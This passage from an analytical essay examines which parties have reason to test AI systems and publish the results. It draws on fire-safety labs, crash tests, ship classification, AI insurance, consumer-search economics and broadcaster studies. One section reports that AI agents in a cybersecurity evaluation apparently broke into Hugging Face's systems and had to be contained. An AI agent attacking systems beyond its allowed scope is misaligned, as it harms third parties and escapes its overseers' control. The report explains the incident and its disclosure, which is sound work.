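At first the laboratory mainly sent its reports to insurers. In 1906 it began to put labels on approved products, where any shopper could see them. In a 1914 speech, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), Merrill said the aim was to let property owners everywhere tell good fire-safety products from bad ones. He also called it a fallacy to judge a factory's whole output by one sample. His inspectors visited about 1,000 factories, and manufacturers had used 40 million labels in the previous year.

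In 1917 the laboratory separated its finances from the insurers and began to rely on manufacturers' fees. The insurers had worried about being drawn into lawsuits over the laboratory's decisions, and Merrill wanted outsiders to stop seeing it as the insurers' tool. Manufacturers paid because the label helped them sell. The new arrangement gave the laboratory a reason to please its customers, but manufacturers had to pay whether or not their products passed, and only about half of the products passed. Panels of experts with no business interest in the products also reviewed the findings.

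The fees made the laboratory self-supporting. Its revenue reached $351.5 million in 1997, according to the company profile *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. The label also spread quickly, and by 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried it, according to UL's *Lessons Learned From Chicago’s Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. These figures show that manufacturers valued the label, but they don't measure how many fires it prevented.

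According to the laboratory's own history, its work helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos does resist fire, and fire insurers were paying for tests of fire resistance. They had no stake in the lung diseases it caused decades later.

### Crash tests

Three associations of American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It became a research body in 1969 under William Haddon, a physician who had led the federal road safety agency. It opened a crash-test centre in Virginia in 1992 and started its frontal crash ratings in 1995. Insurers pay for the Institute's work, and it publishes its ratings free of charge. A sister organisation combines insurers' claims records and publishes losses by car model, which no single insurer could calculate as reliably.

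The evidence that non-payers benefit is stronger for cars than for boilers or electrical goods. The Institute compared real crashes and found that drivers of cars rated good in its original frontal test were 46 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The same comparison for a side test introduced in 2003 showed a 70 per cent lower risk of death in crashes on the driver's side. These are the Institute's own figures, and they could be exaggerated if careful drivers choose safer cars, although the researchers adjusted for factors such as the driver's age and the car's weight.

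Manufacturers redesigned cars to score better, so even buyers who had never seen a rating got safer cars. But the improvements could be limited to what the Institute tested. In 2012 it introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that side. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating.

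### Ship classification

Shipping has relied for much longer on inspectors paid by the owners of the ships they inspect. In the 1760s, insurers at Edward Lloyd's coffee house in London began publishing a register that graded ships' hulls and equipment, to help them set premiums. Shipowners who thought the grades unfair started their own register in 1799. Competition nearly bankrupted both registers before they merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register, which charged owners for surveys. Similar bodies, called classification societies, now set standards for ships and inspect them throughout their working lives.

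Shipowners choose which classification society to pay, and they can switch if they find one too strict. In 1999 the tanker Erika broke up off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It had switched to the Italian society RINA the year before, and French courts later held RINA liable along with others.

Classification societies also have a reputation to protect, since insurers and ports would stop trusting a society that passed every ship. European port authorities publish how often they detain ships certified by each society, so a careless society risks exposure. But a weakness in a ship's hull may take years to show, and the society collects its fees in the meantime.

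### Exclusions and "silent" cover

Most companies that use AI have never bought an insurance policy that mentions it. If a chatbot's advice loses a customer money, the company may claim on its general or professional liability insurance, which wasn't written with AI in mind. Insurers call this "silent" cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports an estimate that silent cover makes up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and some in the industry consider such warnings exaggerated and part of a sales campaign.

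*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report led by AIUC, cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing AI agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their results is only weak evidence that insurers are too optimistic.

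Some insurers are responding by removing AI from their policies. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording most American commercial insurers use, issued forms that let insurers exclude generative AI. One form removes cover for both physical injury and harms such as defamation, and another removes it only for harms such as defamation.

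Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, while American insurers concentrate on exclusions. In *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, McGee (2026) reported in September that CFC had added AI to its intellectual property policy. An insurer that explicitly promises to pay for AI losses has a clearer reason to examine the AI than one whose policy doesn't mention it, and an insurer that excludes those losses no longer has that reason.

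### What AI insurers test

Munich Re has insured AI performance since 2018. A seller might guarantee that its software will catch 95 per cent of fraudulent payments and promise to compensate customers if it doesn't. Munich Re examines the software's performance before agreeing to reimburse the seller. This is the closest insurance comes to checking a capability claim, because the insurer loses money if the claim is false. Michael von Gablenz, Munich Re's head of AI insurance, said in Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) that no technical method can fully prevent a model from making errors.

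Armilla, a specialist insurer that arranges cover through Lloyd's, tests models for vulnerabilities before insuring them and checks whether the client's risk management meets international standards. When it launched its product in 2025, its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. To pay such a claim, the insurer has to know how accurate the chatbot was at the start. Armilla won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health uses, where errors could be most harmful. Under a February 2026 arrangement, the insurer Chaucer covers cyberattacks and service failures, and a separate Armilla policy covers faulty AI output, with limits of 25 million dollars or more per organisation (Chaucer and Armilla, 2026).

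AIUC wrote its own standard, AIUC-1, which covers security, reliability and other risks of AI agents. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that the voice agents of ElevenLabs, an audio company, went through more than 5,000 simulations based on real failures as part of certification. Insurers then offered a policy that covers mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Lovable had become the first platform for coding agents to earn the certificate.

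| Cover | What the insurer or certifier examines | What outsiders can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's performance cover | How well the AI performs the guaranteed task | The guarantee, if the seller advertises it |
| Armilla's cover | The model's weaknesses and the client's risk management | That the client has cover, if it says so |
| Cover based on AIUC-1 | The agent's behaviour in simulations, and its safeguards | The text of the standard and who holds a certificate |
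| Policy that excludes AI | Nothing | That the insurer will not pay |

None of these insurers routinely publishes its test results. A certificate helps other buyers of the same product, as a label on a fire extinguisher does. But the certificate doesn't show buyers whether the agent failed 5 of the 5,000 simulations or 200, and a company that fails can keep the attempt private.

AIUC also profits from the standard and the insurance, so it has a reason to certify many companies. If too many certified agents fail, the insurers behind the policies will lose money and may withdraw. That risk restrains AIUC more than a shipowner's influence over its surveyor would suggest, but only after the losses occur.

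### Loss records, visible causes and shared defects

Insurers of boilers and cars could learn from past accidents. Trout and colleagues doubt that AI insurers can do the same, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete is doubling about every four months and insurers can learn little about this year's agents from last year's claims. They suggest using performance tests in place of claims records. Hartford's founders also had little data, and according to Fitch they set their first premiums largely by judgement. But a boiler built in 1880 worked much like one built in 1870, so the company's records became more useful as they grew.

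The causes of accidents were also easier to identify than AI errors are. A burst boiler leaves wreckage and witnesses, but a company may never discover that it lost money because an AI made up a figure. In that case it makes no claim, so the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to test for that kind of error.

Correlated losses, which strike many policyholders together, are the greatest difference. Suppose an insurer sells n policies that each pay L = 1 million dollars with probability p = 1 per cent a year. The expected cost is 10,000 dollars a policy. If ρ is the correlation between any two policyholders' losses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for always together, the typical variation in cost per policy (its standard deviation) is

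L × √(p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With 1,000 unrelated policies, the variation is about 3,100 dollars. With 100,000 it is about 310, so a larger insurer can predict its costs better. If ρ is only 0.05, the variation is about 22,000 dollars in both cases, more than twice the expected cost, so selling more policies no longer makes the insurer safer. It must hold much more money in reserve and charge for doing so.

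Trout and colleagues report that three providers of underlying models account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of 400 or 500 million dollars at one company. He was more worried that a failure in a widely used model would lead to thousands of claims at once. The consultancy Deloitte projects AI insurance premiums of up to 4.8 billion dollars a year by 2032. Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with 100 billion dollars of direct damage possible, which would equal about 21 years of premiums at that level.

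But a shared defect doesn't always cause simultaneous losses. Every car of one model may have the same weak door, yet the cars crash on different days. If a language model often misreads termination clauses, the law firms using it will have losses at different times, and an insurer that sees the first few claims can warn the other firms. Simultaneous losses are more likely when an attacker finds a trick that works on every copy of a model, or when an update breaks many customers' systems overnight.

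### Will insurers do it again?

Correlated losses give an insurer a strong reason to test. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 policyholders who rely on one model, and each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a defect that would cost each of them 1 million dollars. The expected loss is 10 million dollars a year. A test that halved the chance would save the insurer 5 million dollars a year, and if the developer repaired the defect, every other user would benefit too. An insurer that has excluded such losses saves nothing by testing. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the models. This is sensible for an insurer that could go bankrupt, but it leaves AI insurers checking how each customer uses a model, with little reason to check the model itself.

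Trout and colleagues argue that insurers could overcome this by cooperating, as they did over electricity and car safety. They propose a shared database of incidents and a research body similar to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and they expect policies worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry coordinates. There seems to be demand, since more than 90 per cent of business leaders in one survey they cite wanted insurance designed for advanced AI, but the survey doesn't show what they would pay. Insurers also don't cooperate automatically. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, failed to work together or encouraged policyholders to take safety measures only for show.

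Developers also differ from factory owners in how easily they can be insured. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 study of outside checks on leading AI companies, considers insurance more plausible for the risks of using AI than for those of developing the most advanced models, which are too uncertain. If insurers covered those who use AI, the study argues, these users would prefer models that had passed an audit, and developers would have a reason to seek one. According to the study, this depends on audits revealing something about safety and on insurers being clear about what they cover.

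Trout's analysis is more pessimistic about what insurers will do unless required to. He finds that insurance does least to reduce harm from small losses and faulty products, because customers and courts already punish sellers for those. It could do most for catastrophes, which companies tend to underestimate and could not afford to pay for. He therefore recommends that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. That insurer would bear all of any insured loss, so it couldn't leave the testing to a competitor. But the developers would own the insurer that tested them, much as shipowners are the customers of the societies that inspect their ships. However, each developer would also have to help pay for the others' accidents.

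## Does one party's checking help other users?

Fire insurers' tests helped shoppers who had never paid for them, because the laboratory printed its label on the products. An influential theory in law and economics holds that careful buyers, whom scholars call the informed minority, can protect careless ones by shopping, even without a label. If the theory held for AI, the bank's tests would help the million small users even if the bank never shared the results.

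### The informed minority

In *Bargains and Ripoffs* (1977), Salop and Stiglitz modeled a market in which some buyers know where the lowest prices are and the rest pick a shop at random. The informed buyers always go to a cheap shop, so a shop that wants their business has to keep its price low. Uninformed buyers who happen to walk in pay the same price.

How much this helps depends on how many buyers are informed. Varian (1980) modeled this in *A Model of Sales*, where shops keep changing their prices. Suppose two shops sell an item that costs them nothing to supply, and every buyer would pay up to a dollar for it. If nobody compares prices, both shops charge a dollar. If everybody does, the price falls to zero. If half the buyers compare, they pay about 45 cents on average and the others pay about 55, so even the buyers who don't compare save about 45 cents each relative to when nobody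 does.

More competition doesn't necessarily help careless buyers. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, points out that in Varian's model extra shops lower the average price for careful buyers but raise it for careless ones, because each shop becomes less likely to be the cheapest and so concentrates on customers who don't compare prices. With four shops in the example, careful buyers pay about 35 cents and careless ones about 65.

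The legal scholar Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde extended the idea from prices to contract terms. In *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), they argued that before stepping in, a court or legislature should ask whether enough consumers compare offers to make sellers compete, and that the fact that many consumers are uninformed does not alone justify intervention.

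Schwartz and Wilde illustrated what "enough" means with electric clothes dryers. Suppose each dryer costs a shop 200 dollars plus 200 towards rent and other fixed costs, so the competitive price is 400, and buyers would pay up to 500. A shop that charges 500 earns 300 on each dryer before fixed costs, but it sells only to people who don't compare. It needs two thirds of its usual sales to cover its fixed costs, so it loses money if more than a third of buyers compare. They cited surveys in which at least 35 per cent of people buying such appliances had visited more than one shop.

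The share of buyers who must compare rises with the value buyers place on the product. If people would pay 1,000 dollars for the same dryer, an overpriced shop could survive on a quarter of its usual sales, so three quarters of buyers would have to compare. People who value an AI service far above what it costs to provide may therefore need a large share of careful buyers to protect them.

The two theories also differ about who must compare prices. In Salop and Stiglitz's model, everyone gets the competitive price only if a substantial number of buyers can compare at no cost, because otherwise every shop can safely add a little to its price. Schwartz and Wilde's model needs only enough buyers who visit several shops whatever they find at the first, perhaps because they enjoy shopping or are already in town. Some people compare AI models for pleasure, but they probably don't compare them on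 shipping contracts.

Schwartz and Wilde added that careful buyers protect careless ones only if both groups want roughly the same things and sellers cannot tell them apart. A shop that could recognise careless buyers would charge them more.

### Two shoppers in a thousand

For decades, lawyers and judges used the informed minority as an argument against regulating standard contracts, with little evidence that the minority was large enough. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tested whether it was by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read at most a small part.

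In an earlier version with a smaller sample, Bakos and colleagues (2009) estimated that a seller would lose more money by promising maintenance and support, a term buyers like, than by losing every informed buyer. They thought this would probably still be true with ten or even a hundred times as many informed buyers. Suppose a company earns 40 dollars on each of 1,000 customers, and the promise would cost it 1 dollar per customer. The promise would cost 1,000 dollars, while losing two informed buyers would cost 80 dollars.

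Sellers may still offer fair terms because they care about their reputations, as Bakos and colleagues acknowledged. Their study also covered only one kind of product and a document that most people find tedious. Users have more reason to check AI answers than to read licences, so more of them may do it. But Reeves (2026) reported in a Press Gazette comment article, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A user who opens a link has also checked only her own answer, and has not compared ChatGPT with anything else.

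Too few buyers compare prices, in Armstrong's account, also because they can free ride on those who do. Once most buyers compare, a buyer who doesn't will pay nearly as little as the rest. Protecting careless buyers can make this worse. In his example with two shops, comparing prices costs each buyer 5 cents, about 95 per cent of buyers do it, and everyone ends up about 10 cents out of pocket. If the government capped the price at 25 cents, comparing would save so little that nobody would do it, and both shops would charge 25 cents.

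### Leaving and repairing

In these theories, informed buyers protect others by threatening to leave, so their share of the market matters. The bank instead protects others by getting a defect repaired, and one person finding the defect may be enough. If 0.2% of a million users tested a model carefully, 2,000 people would be looking for defects. That is too few for the loss of their subscriptions to worry the developer, but more than enough to find a common defect.

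A repair has to pass through more hands than a price cut, though. For the bank's tests to help the small users:

- the defect must also affect the work that they do with the model;
- the bank must tell the developer about it or publish it;
- the developer must repair the shared model, not just the bank's own service;
- the developer must be unable to treat customers who check better than those who don't.

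Small users gain nothing if any one of these conditions fails completely, but some of them benefit if the conditions hold in part. Suppose the bank buys three batches of tests, as before, for 300,000 dollars. The tests save the bank 875,000 dollars and could save the small users 5.25 million if the repairs reached all of them.

| Share of small users who get the repairs | Bank's net gain (dollars) | Small users' savings (dollars) | Total gain (dollars) | Batches worth buying for the group |
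|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 575,000 | 0 | 575,000 | 3 |
| Half | 575,000 | 2,625,000 | 3,200,000 | 5 |
| All | 575,000 | 5,250,000 | 5,825,000 | 6 |

The bank's net gain is the same in every row, so it buys three batches whether its tests help a million other people or none. Someone who knew only that the bank was testing the model could not tell whether the public gained $575,000 or ten times as much.

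If the repairs help only the bank, the three batches it buys are the right number. If they also help other users, more batches are worth buying, and the bank buys two too few when half the users benefit and three too few when all do. Checking is undersupplied in Olson's sense only when it helps others.

Each condition may also be likely but not certain. If each held 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 24 per cent of the time, and the small users could expect to save about 1.3 million dollars instead of 5.25 million.

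### When a bank would rather keep quiet

A company that finds a fault can often work around it. Suppose the model misreads the income of self-employed borrowers. If the developer repairs the fault, the bank saves 500,000 dollars. If the bank doesn't report it and has its staff read those applications, it saves 440,000 dollars after paying for their time. Reporting the fault is therefore worth 60,000 dollars to the bank, as long as no competitor uses the model.

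If a rival bank does use it, the rival will keep turning away good self-employed borrowers, and some of them will come to the first bank. Let g be the profit on those borrowers. The bank does better by keeping quiet when

g > 500,000 − 440,000

An extra 60,000 dollars of profit is enough for the bank to keep the defect secret, although the repair might have saved the small users millions. Telling the developer in confidence doesn't help the bank, because the developer would repair the rival's service too.

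A finding is most likely to stay secret when the companies that could use it compete with the finder, and those are often the companies with the most similar work. For example, a defect in how a model reads loan applications matters to other lenders, and a bank has little reason to help its competitors. The bank has more reason to share the finding if it cannot work around the defect, or if it has lent a rival money and would suffer from its losses. A hospital that finds a fault in a model used mainly by law firms would not be helping competitors by reporting it.

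Catalini and colleagues expect companies to guard their records of AI failures in this way. They use the term "ground truth" for reliable records of what the right answer turned out to be, such as which AI-approved loans failed and why. They advise companies to build up these records and governments to treat them as public goods. The advice to governments becomes necessary once companies follow theirs, because companies that can't see each other's records repeat each other's mistakes. If thirty companies each lose $20,000 before discovering the same error, they lose $600,000 in total, even though copying the first company's record would have cost almost nothing.

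However, companies keep some records only because they can keep them secret. If records cost a company 40,000 dollars to keep, save it 20,000 in errors, and win it 30,000 from slower rivals, the company keeps them. If it had to share them and lost that advantage, it would not keep them, and there would be nothing to share. Public provision avoids this problem because the collector doesn't need an advantage to recover its costs, but a government would have trouble collecting records of errors that happen inside private companies.

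### Contracts that forbid publication

Some companies would publish their results but have signed contracts that forbid it. Software engineers call this kind of term a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In the early 1980s he tested several database programs, and Oracle's performed poorly. Oracle later barred its customers from publishing test results without permission, and other database companies copied the clause.

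Sellers can defend these clauses on the grounds that a careless tester can configure a product badly and publish a misleading result. The harness disputes over ARC-AGI-3 are evidence that the configuration can matter more than the product. But a buyer can judge a test if the tester has to describe it. Amazon's cloud computing terms, for example, allow customers to publish benchmarks if they include enough information for others to repeat them. In return, customers must let Amazon test their own products.

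In 2003 a New York court also stopped Network Associates, which made the McAfee antivirus program, from telling customers they needed its consent to publish reviews. Since 2016 American federal law has voided most terms that forbid reviews in standard consumer contracts. That law doesn't cover a contract that a law firm negotiates with an AI vendor, and the firm is likely to have run more revealing tests than consumers have.

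Under a publication ban, a customer can still report a defect to the developer, so small users might still get the repair. But they lose the chance to learn that earlier answers they relied on were wrong, and other buyers can't consider the defect when choosing a model. The developer also faces less pressure to repair anything.

### What the developer repairs

Suppose the bank pays a developer 2 million dollars a year and threatens to leave over the defect. The developer can add a filter to the bank's service for 50,000 dollars or retrain the shared model for 600,000. Either would keep the bank as a customer. If the small users don't know about the defect, none of them will leave over it, so the developer chooses the filter. It would retrain the model only if it expected retraining to be worth at least 550,000 dollars more than the filter, for example because a newspaper had reported the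 defect. Publication can therefore extend a repair to the small users as well as speed it up.

But separate repairs accumulate, and a developer that maintained a different filter for each of 500 business customers might find it cheaper to correct the next version of the model for everyone. The small users would then benefit after a delay, if the defect was still harming them.

A repair can also reach every user and still fix almost nothing. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had said he went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had helped expose the scandal. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write his name or one of a few others. They included Jonathan Turley, an American law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to a harassment accusation. Ars Technica connected several of the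 names to people who had complained.

OpenAI's block on the name Brian Hood protected him from ChatGPT's false claims, but it did not protect anyone else from false criminal accusations. It also stopped users from asking about other people with the same name. Hood had a stake in his own reputation, and OpenAI fixed the problem for him. Stopping the model from inventing convictions would have been far harder, and no complainant had enough at stake, or enough influence, to insist on it.

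### Broadcasters test the news

The best public evidence on whether published findings lead to repairs comes from broadcasters. In February 2025 the BBC reported significant problems in more than half of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then helped the BBC repeat the work on a larger scale. For EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the 2,709 answers they rated.

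The broadcasters had a concentrated stake in the result. In BBC research, 42 per cent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, so a broadcaster can lose its audience's trust because of an AI's mistake. Broadcasters also want AI companies to link to their work prominently and to ask before using it.

Those interests probably influenced what the journalists measured. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant faults in 31 per cent of answers, such as a citation that did not support the claim. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 per cent. A broadcaster cares a lot about being credited with something it never said, but the accuracy figure matters more to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is true. The questions also asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which few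 ordinary users would do.

The defects affect others. They appeared in all 14 languages, and a Polish readership research body repeated the study with similar results (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). Disclosure was not a problem either, as the EBU and BBC also published a toolkit for developers that describes a good answer and lists the errors that need fixing.

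It's harder to tell whether the developers fixed anything in response. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own sample fell from 51 to 37 per cent. The developers may have acted on the first study, or their models may have been improving generally. The two rounds also may not have tested equivalent versions, since the second study reports using the free ones "this time". Gemini still had sourcing problems in 72 per cent of answers, compared with 24 per cent or less for the others, which suggests that much of the fault lay in how Google had built that product and could be fixed. In July 2026 the EBU was still asking for "enforceable accountability" from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

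The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has since begun to test more often. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, or described a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact published its questions and model answers, so anyone can check its judgements. But a developer could correct the answers to those 22 questions and leave similar ones wrong, much as OpenAI blocked a few names, so later rounds will need new questions to detect a general improvement.

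### An intrusion at Hugging Face

Someone can also discover a problem with an AI without testing it. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an attacker had broken into its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that the attack had probably come from its own AI agents, which had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation.

Hugging Face had an obvious stake because the agents had attacked its systems. It also had reason to tell the public, since its customers needed to know their data might be at risk. OpenAI moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks. Other companies whose systems the agents might have entered next benefited without doing this work themselves. In August, OpenAI and two outside research organisations published reports on what had happened, so other developers could also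 learn from it.

The sequence of events doesn't prove that OpenAI would have missed the problem without the disclosure. Unlike the bank, Hugging Face could not protect itself with a private workaround and keep quiet about the cause, because it did not control the agents. Victims who are not customers have less reason to keep a developer's faults secret, but they come forward only after the harm, and only if they notice it.

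### Telling careful users apart

Schwartz and Wilde thought that ordinary shops could rarely cheat careless customers, because shops can't tell which customers are careless. They imagined a shop with 100 customers, half of whom can tell good widgets from bad. If the shop stocks 50 good widgets and 50 bad ones, the experts all want good ones, but the others choose blindly and take 25 of them. The shop then runs out of good widgets and loses some of the experts. If it stocks 75 good and 25 bad, demand for good ones rises to about 87, because the blind choosers now pick them more often. Schwartz and Wilde concluded that shops would tend to specialise in one quality or the other and charge accordingly.

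An AI developer can tell which customers are careful, because they log in and it can see which of them run thousands of test questions. It also negotiates individual contracts with the largest customers. Schwartz and Wilde treated such individual dealings separately, with the sale of a new car as the typical case, and accepted that a seller can discriminate between buyers there. They doubted that this was a serious problem for cars, partly because magazines made so many buyers knowledgeable.

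If a bank tests the model it uses, the developer could give it a larger model, or a version the developer promises not to change, while small users get a cheaper one. This need not be dishonest if the developer advertises two products at two prices, but it is dishonest if users believe the bank's results apply to them. Meta's customised version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena caused similar confusion.

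Careful customers may even profit from such an arrangement. Armstrong calls this a ripoff externality, where careless buyers pay for the careful buyers' good deal. Suppose a developer saves 3 dollars a month on each subscriber by using a cheaper model unless they change a setting, and competition forces it to cut the price by 2 dollars. Subscribers who know about the setting get the better model at a discount. If they told the others, the developer would lose its savings and raise the price again, so they have a small reason to keep quiet.

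Secret shopping makes this kind of discrimination harder. The broadcasters tested the free versions because most people use those, and the bank could do something similar at little cost by putting the same questions through an employee's personal account. If the personal account gave worse answers, the bank would learn that its own tests are a poor guide to the answers small users get, but it would have no financial reason to tell them.

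## What goes unchecked when only parties with large stakes check?

The bank in the earlier examples looks for defects that cost it money, and small users benefit from its checks when the same defects affect them. The theory predicts that nobody will look for defects that cost well-placed parties nothing, or whose costs those parties don't notice.

Suppose a defect costs a party ℓ, of which the party notices and traces to the AI only a fraction q. The party may also gain g from the defect. It will pay C for a test that exposes the defect only if

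q × ℓ − g > C

In every row of this invented table, the defect does $3 million of harm and a test costs $100,000, but nobody would pay for the test.

| Why nobody checks | Example | What the test is worth to the party best placed to run it (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Many people each lose a little | A chatbot's tax advice costs a million people 3 dollars each | 3 |
| The losers are not customers | A hiring tool wrongly rejects 300 applicants, who lose 10,000 dollars each, but the employer still fills its jobs with good people | 0 |
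| The loss comes late or is hard to trace | A planning tool costs a company 3 million dollars over ten years, and the company traces 2 per cent of this to the tool | 60,000 |
| The checker profits from the error | An insurer's model rejects 3 million dollars of valid claims | −3,000,000 |

Regulators and courts can change these figures. For example, a fine or a lawsuit makes the insurer's error costly to the insurer, but only if someone discovers the error.

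### What developers report

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied which harms developers and outsiders report on. They collected the reports that developers published with 186 model releases, and 248 sources that appeared later, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders alone produced 211 of the later sources.

Sixteen volunteers scored how much detail each source gave on seven subjects. Saying nothing scored 0, and a vague remark that a model might show bias scored 1. A result on a named benchmark scored 2 if the source said little about the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to fully understand the test. For energy use and financial costs, a developer could score 1 by publishing technical details, such as the type of chip, that others could use to estimate them. When two volunteers scored the same item independently,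 they gave the same score 85 per cent of the time.

| Subject | Release reports that covered it | Outside evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Energy use and emissions | 41% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 35% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data workers and moderators | 8% | 0 |

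Developers and outsiders both paid most attention to sensitive content. One academic told the researchers that companies already treat toxic output as a business risk because they worry about their reputations, but see less risk in bias or unequal performance. A developer has a concentrated stake in preventing its chatbot from insulting customers, since that would embarrass the company, but it may never receive a complaint if the chatbot works slightly worse for some groups.

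Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outside evaluations 2.64, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. A developer that published nothing about bias counts as a 0, whereas an outside paper is in the data only if it tested something. Judging from the study's other figures, release reports that did cover bias averaged about 2.1 on it, so most of the gap comes from developers that published nothing about it. The scores also measure how much a source disclosed, not whether its tests were sound, and a developer may run tests that it never publishes.

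Reporting on energy use has declined, from an average score of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta once reported on bias in detail but mentioned it only vaguely with its most recent release. The researchers describe a general decline in reporting on bias, but the average for the third quarter of 2025, 1.09, was the highest since early 2023.

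The study also included interviews with ten people who work on evaluations, five of them at companies. One company employee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that companies were playing down bias because of the political climate, and another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject". Olson would expect this, but interviewees also blamed a lack of good methods, especially for privacy and labour. A lack of methods doesn't explain the gap on energy use, because developers had reported on it before. With only ten interviewees, nearly all from North America and Western Europe, the sample can't represent the whole industry.

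Outsiders can test a model for bias without the developer's help, but they can't find out how much electricity the developer used or what it paid its moderators.

### What later studies found

A month later, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Meta, which was in both editions, lost 29 points.

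The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A business can refuse to sign a contract until it sees documentation, while a consumer who asks for the same documents will probably get no answer. The index doesn't test whether this explains the scores, and IBM may have scored 95 because it cares more about openness.

Few published results have a second measurement to confirm them. *Evaluation Cards* found that 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs in its collection had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold about half the time.

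According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), model cards (documents that describe a model) mentioned information security for 288 models, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons for 256, and harmful bias for 183. These are keyword counts, and many safety sections gave only general warnings and described no tests.

Children whose likenesses appear in AI-generated abuse images are harmed by a product they didn't buy. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the documents for OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to child safety, and several products, including Midjourney, had no model card. The other developers may have safeguards they don't describe, but outsiders can't tell.

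### Languages without wealthy customers

Even in a language with millions of speakers, AI can get little checking if few large companies buy it for use in that language. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models handle English and 14 African languages. GPT-4.1 got 18 per cent of mathematics problems wrong in English and 40 per cent in the African languages. Across seven kinds of task, it averaged 81 per cent in English and 67 per cent in the African languages. Every model tested did worse on average in the African languages. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

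Some languages are missing from the tests altogether. Azime and colleagues cite a source that calls Nigerian Pidgin the most widely spoken language in Africa. But it isn't among the 200 languages in FLORES-200, a standard translation benchmark that researchers have used to build other tests.

An MLCommons–Masakhane grant paid for the report. MLCommons is a consortium whose members include AI companies, and Masakhane is a network of researchers who work on African languages. Speakers of these languages would have struggled to raise the money themselves, because each would gain little from the result.

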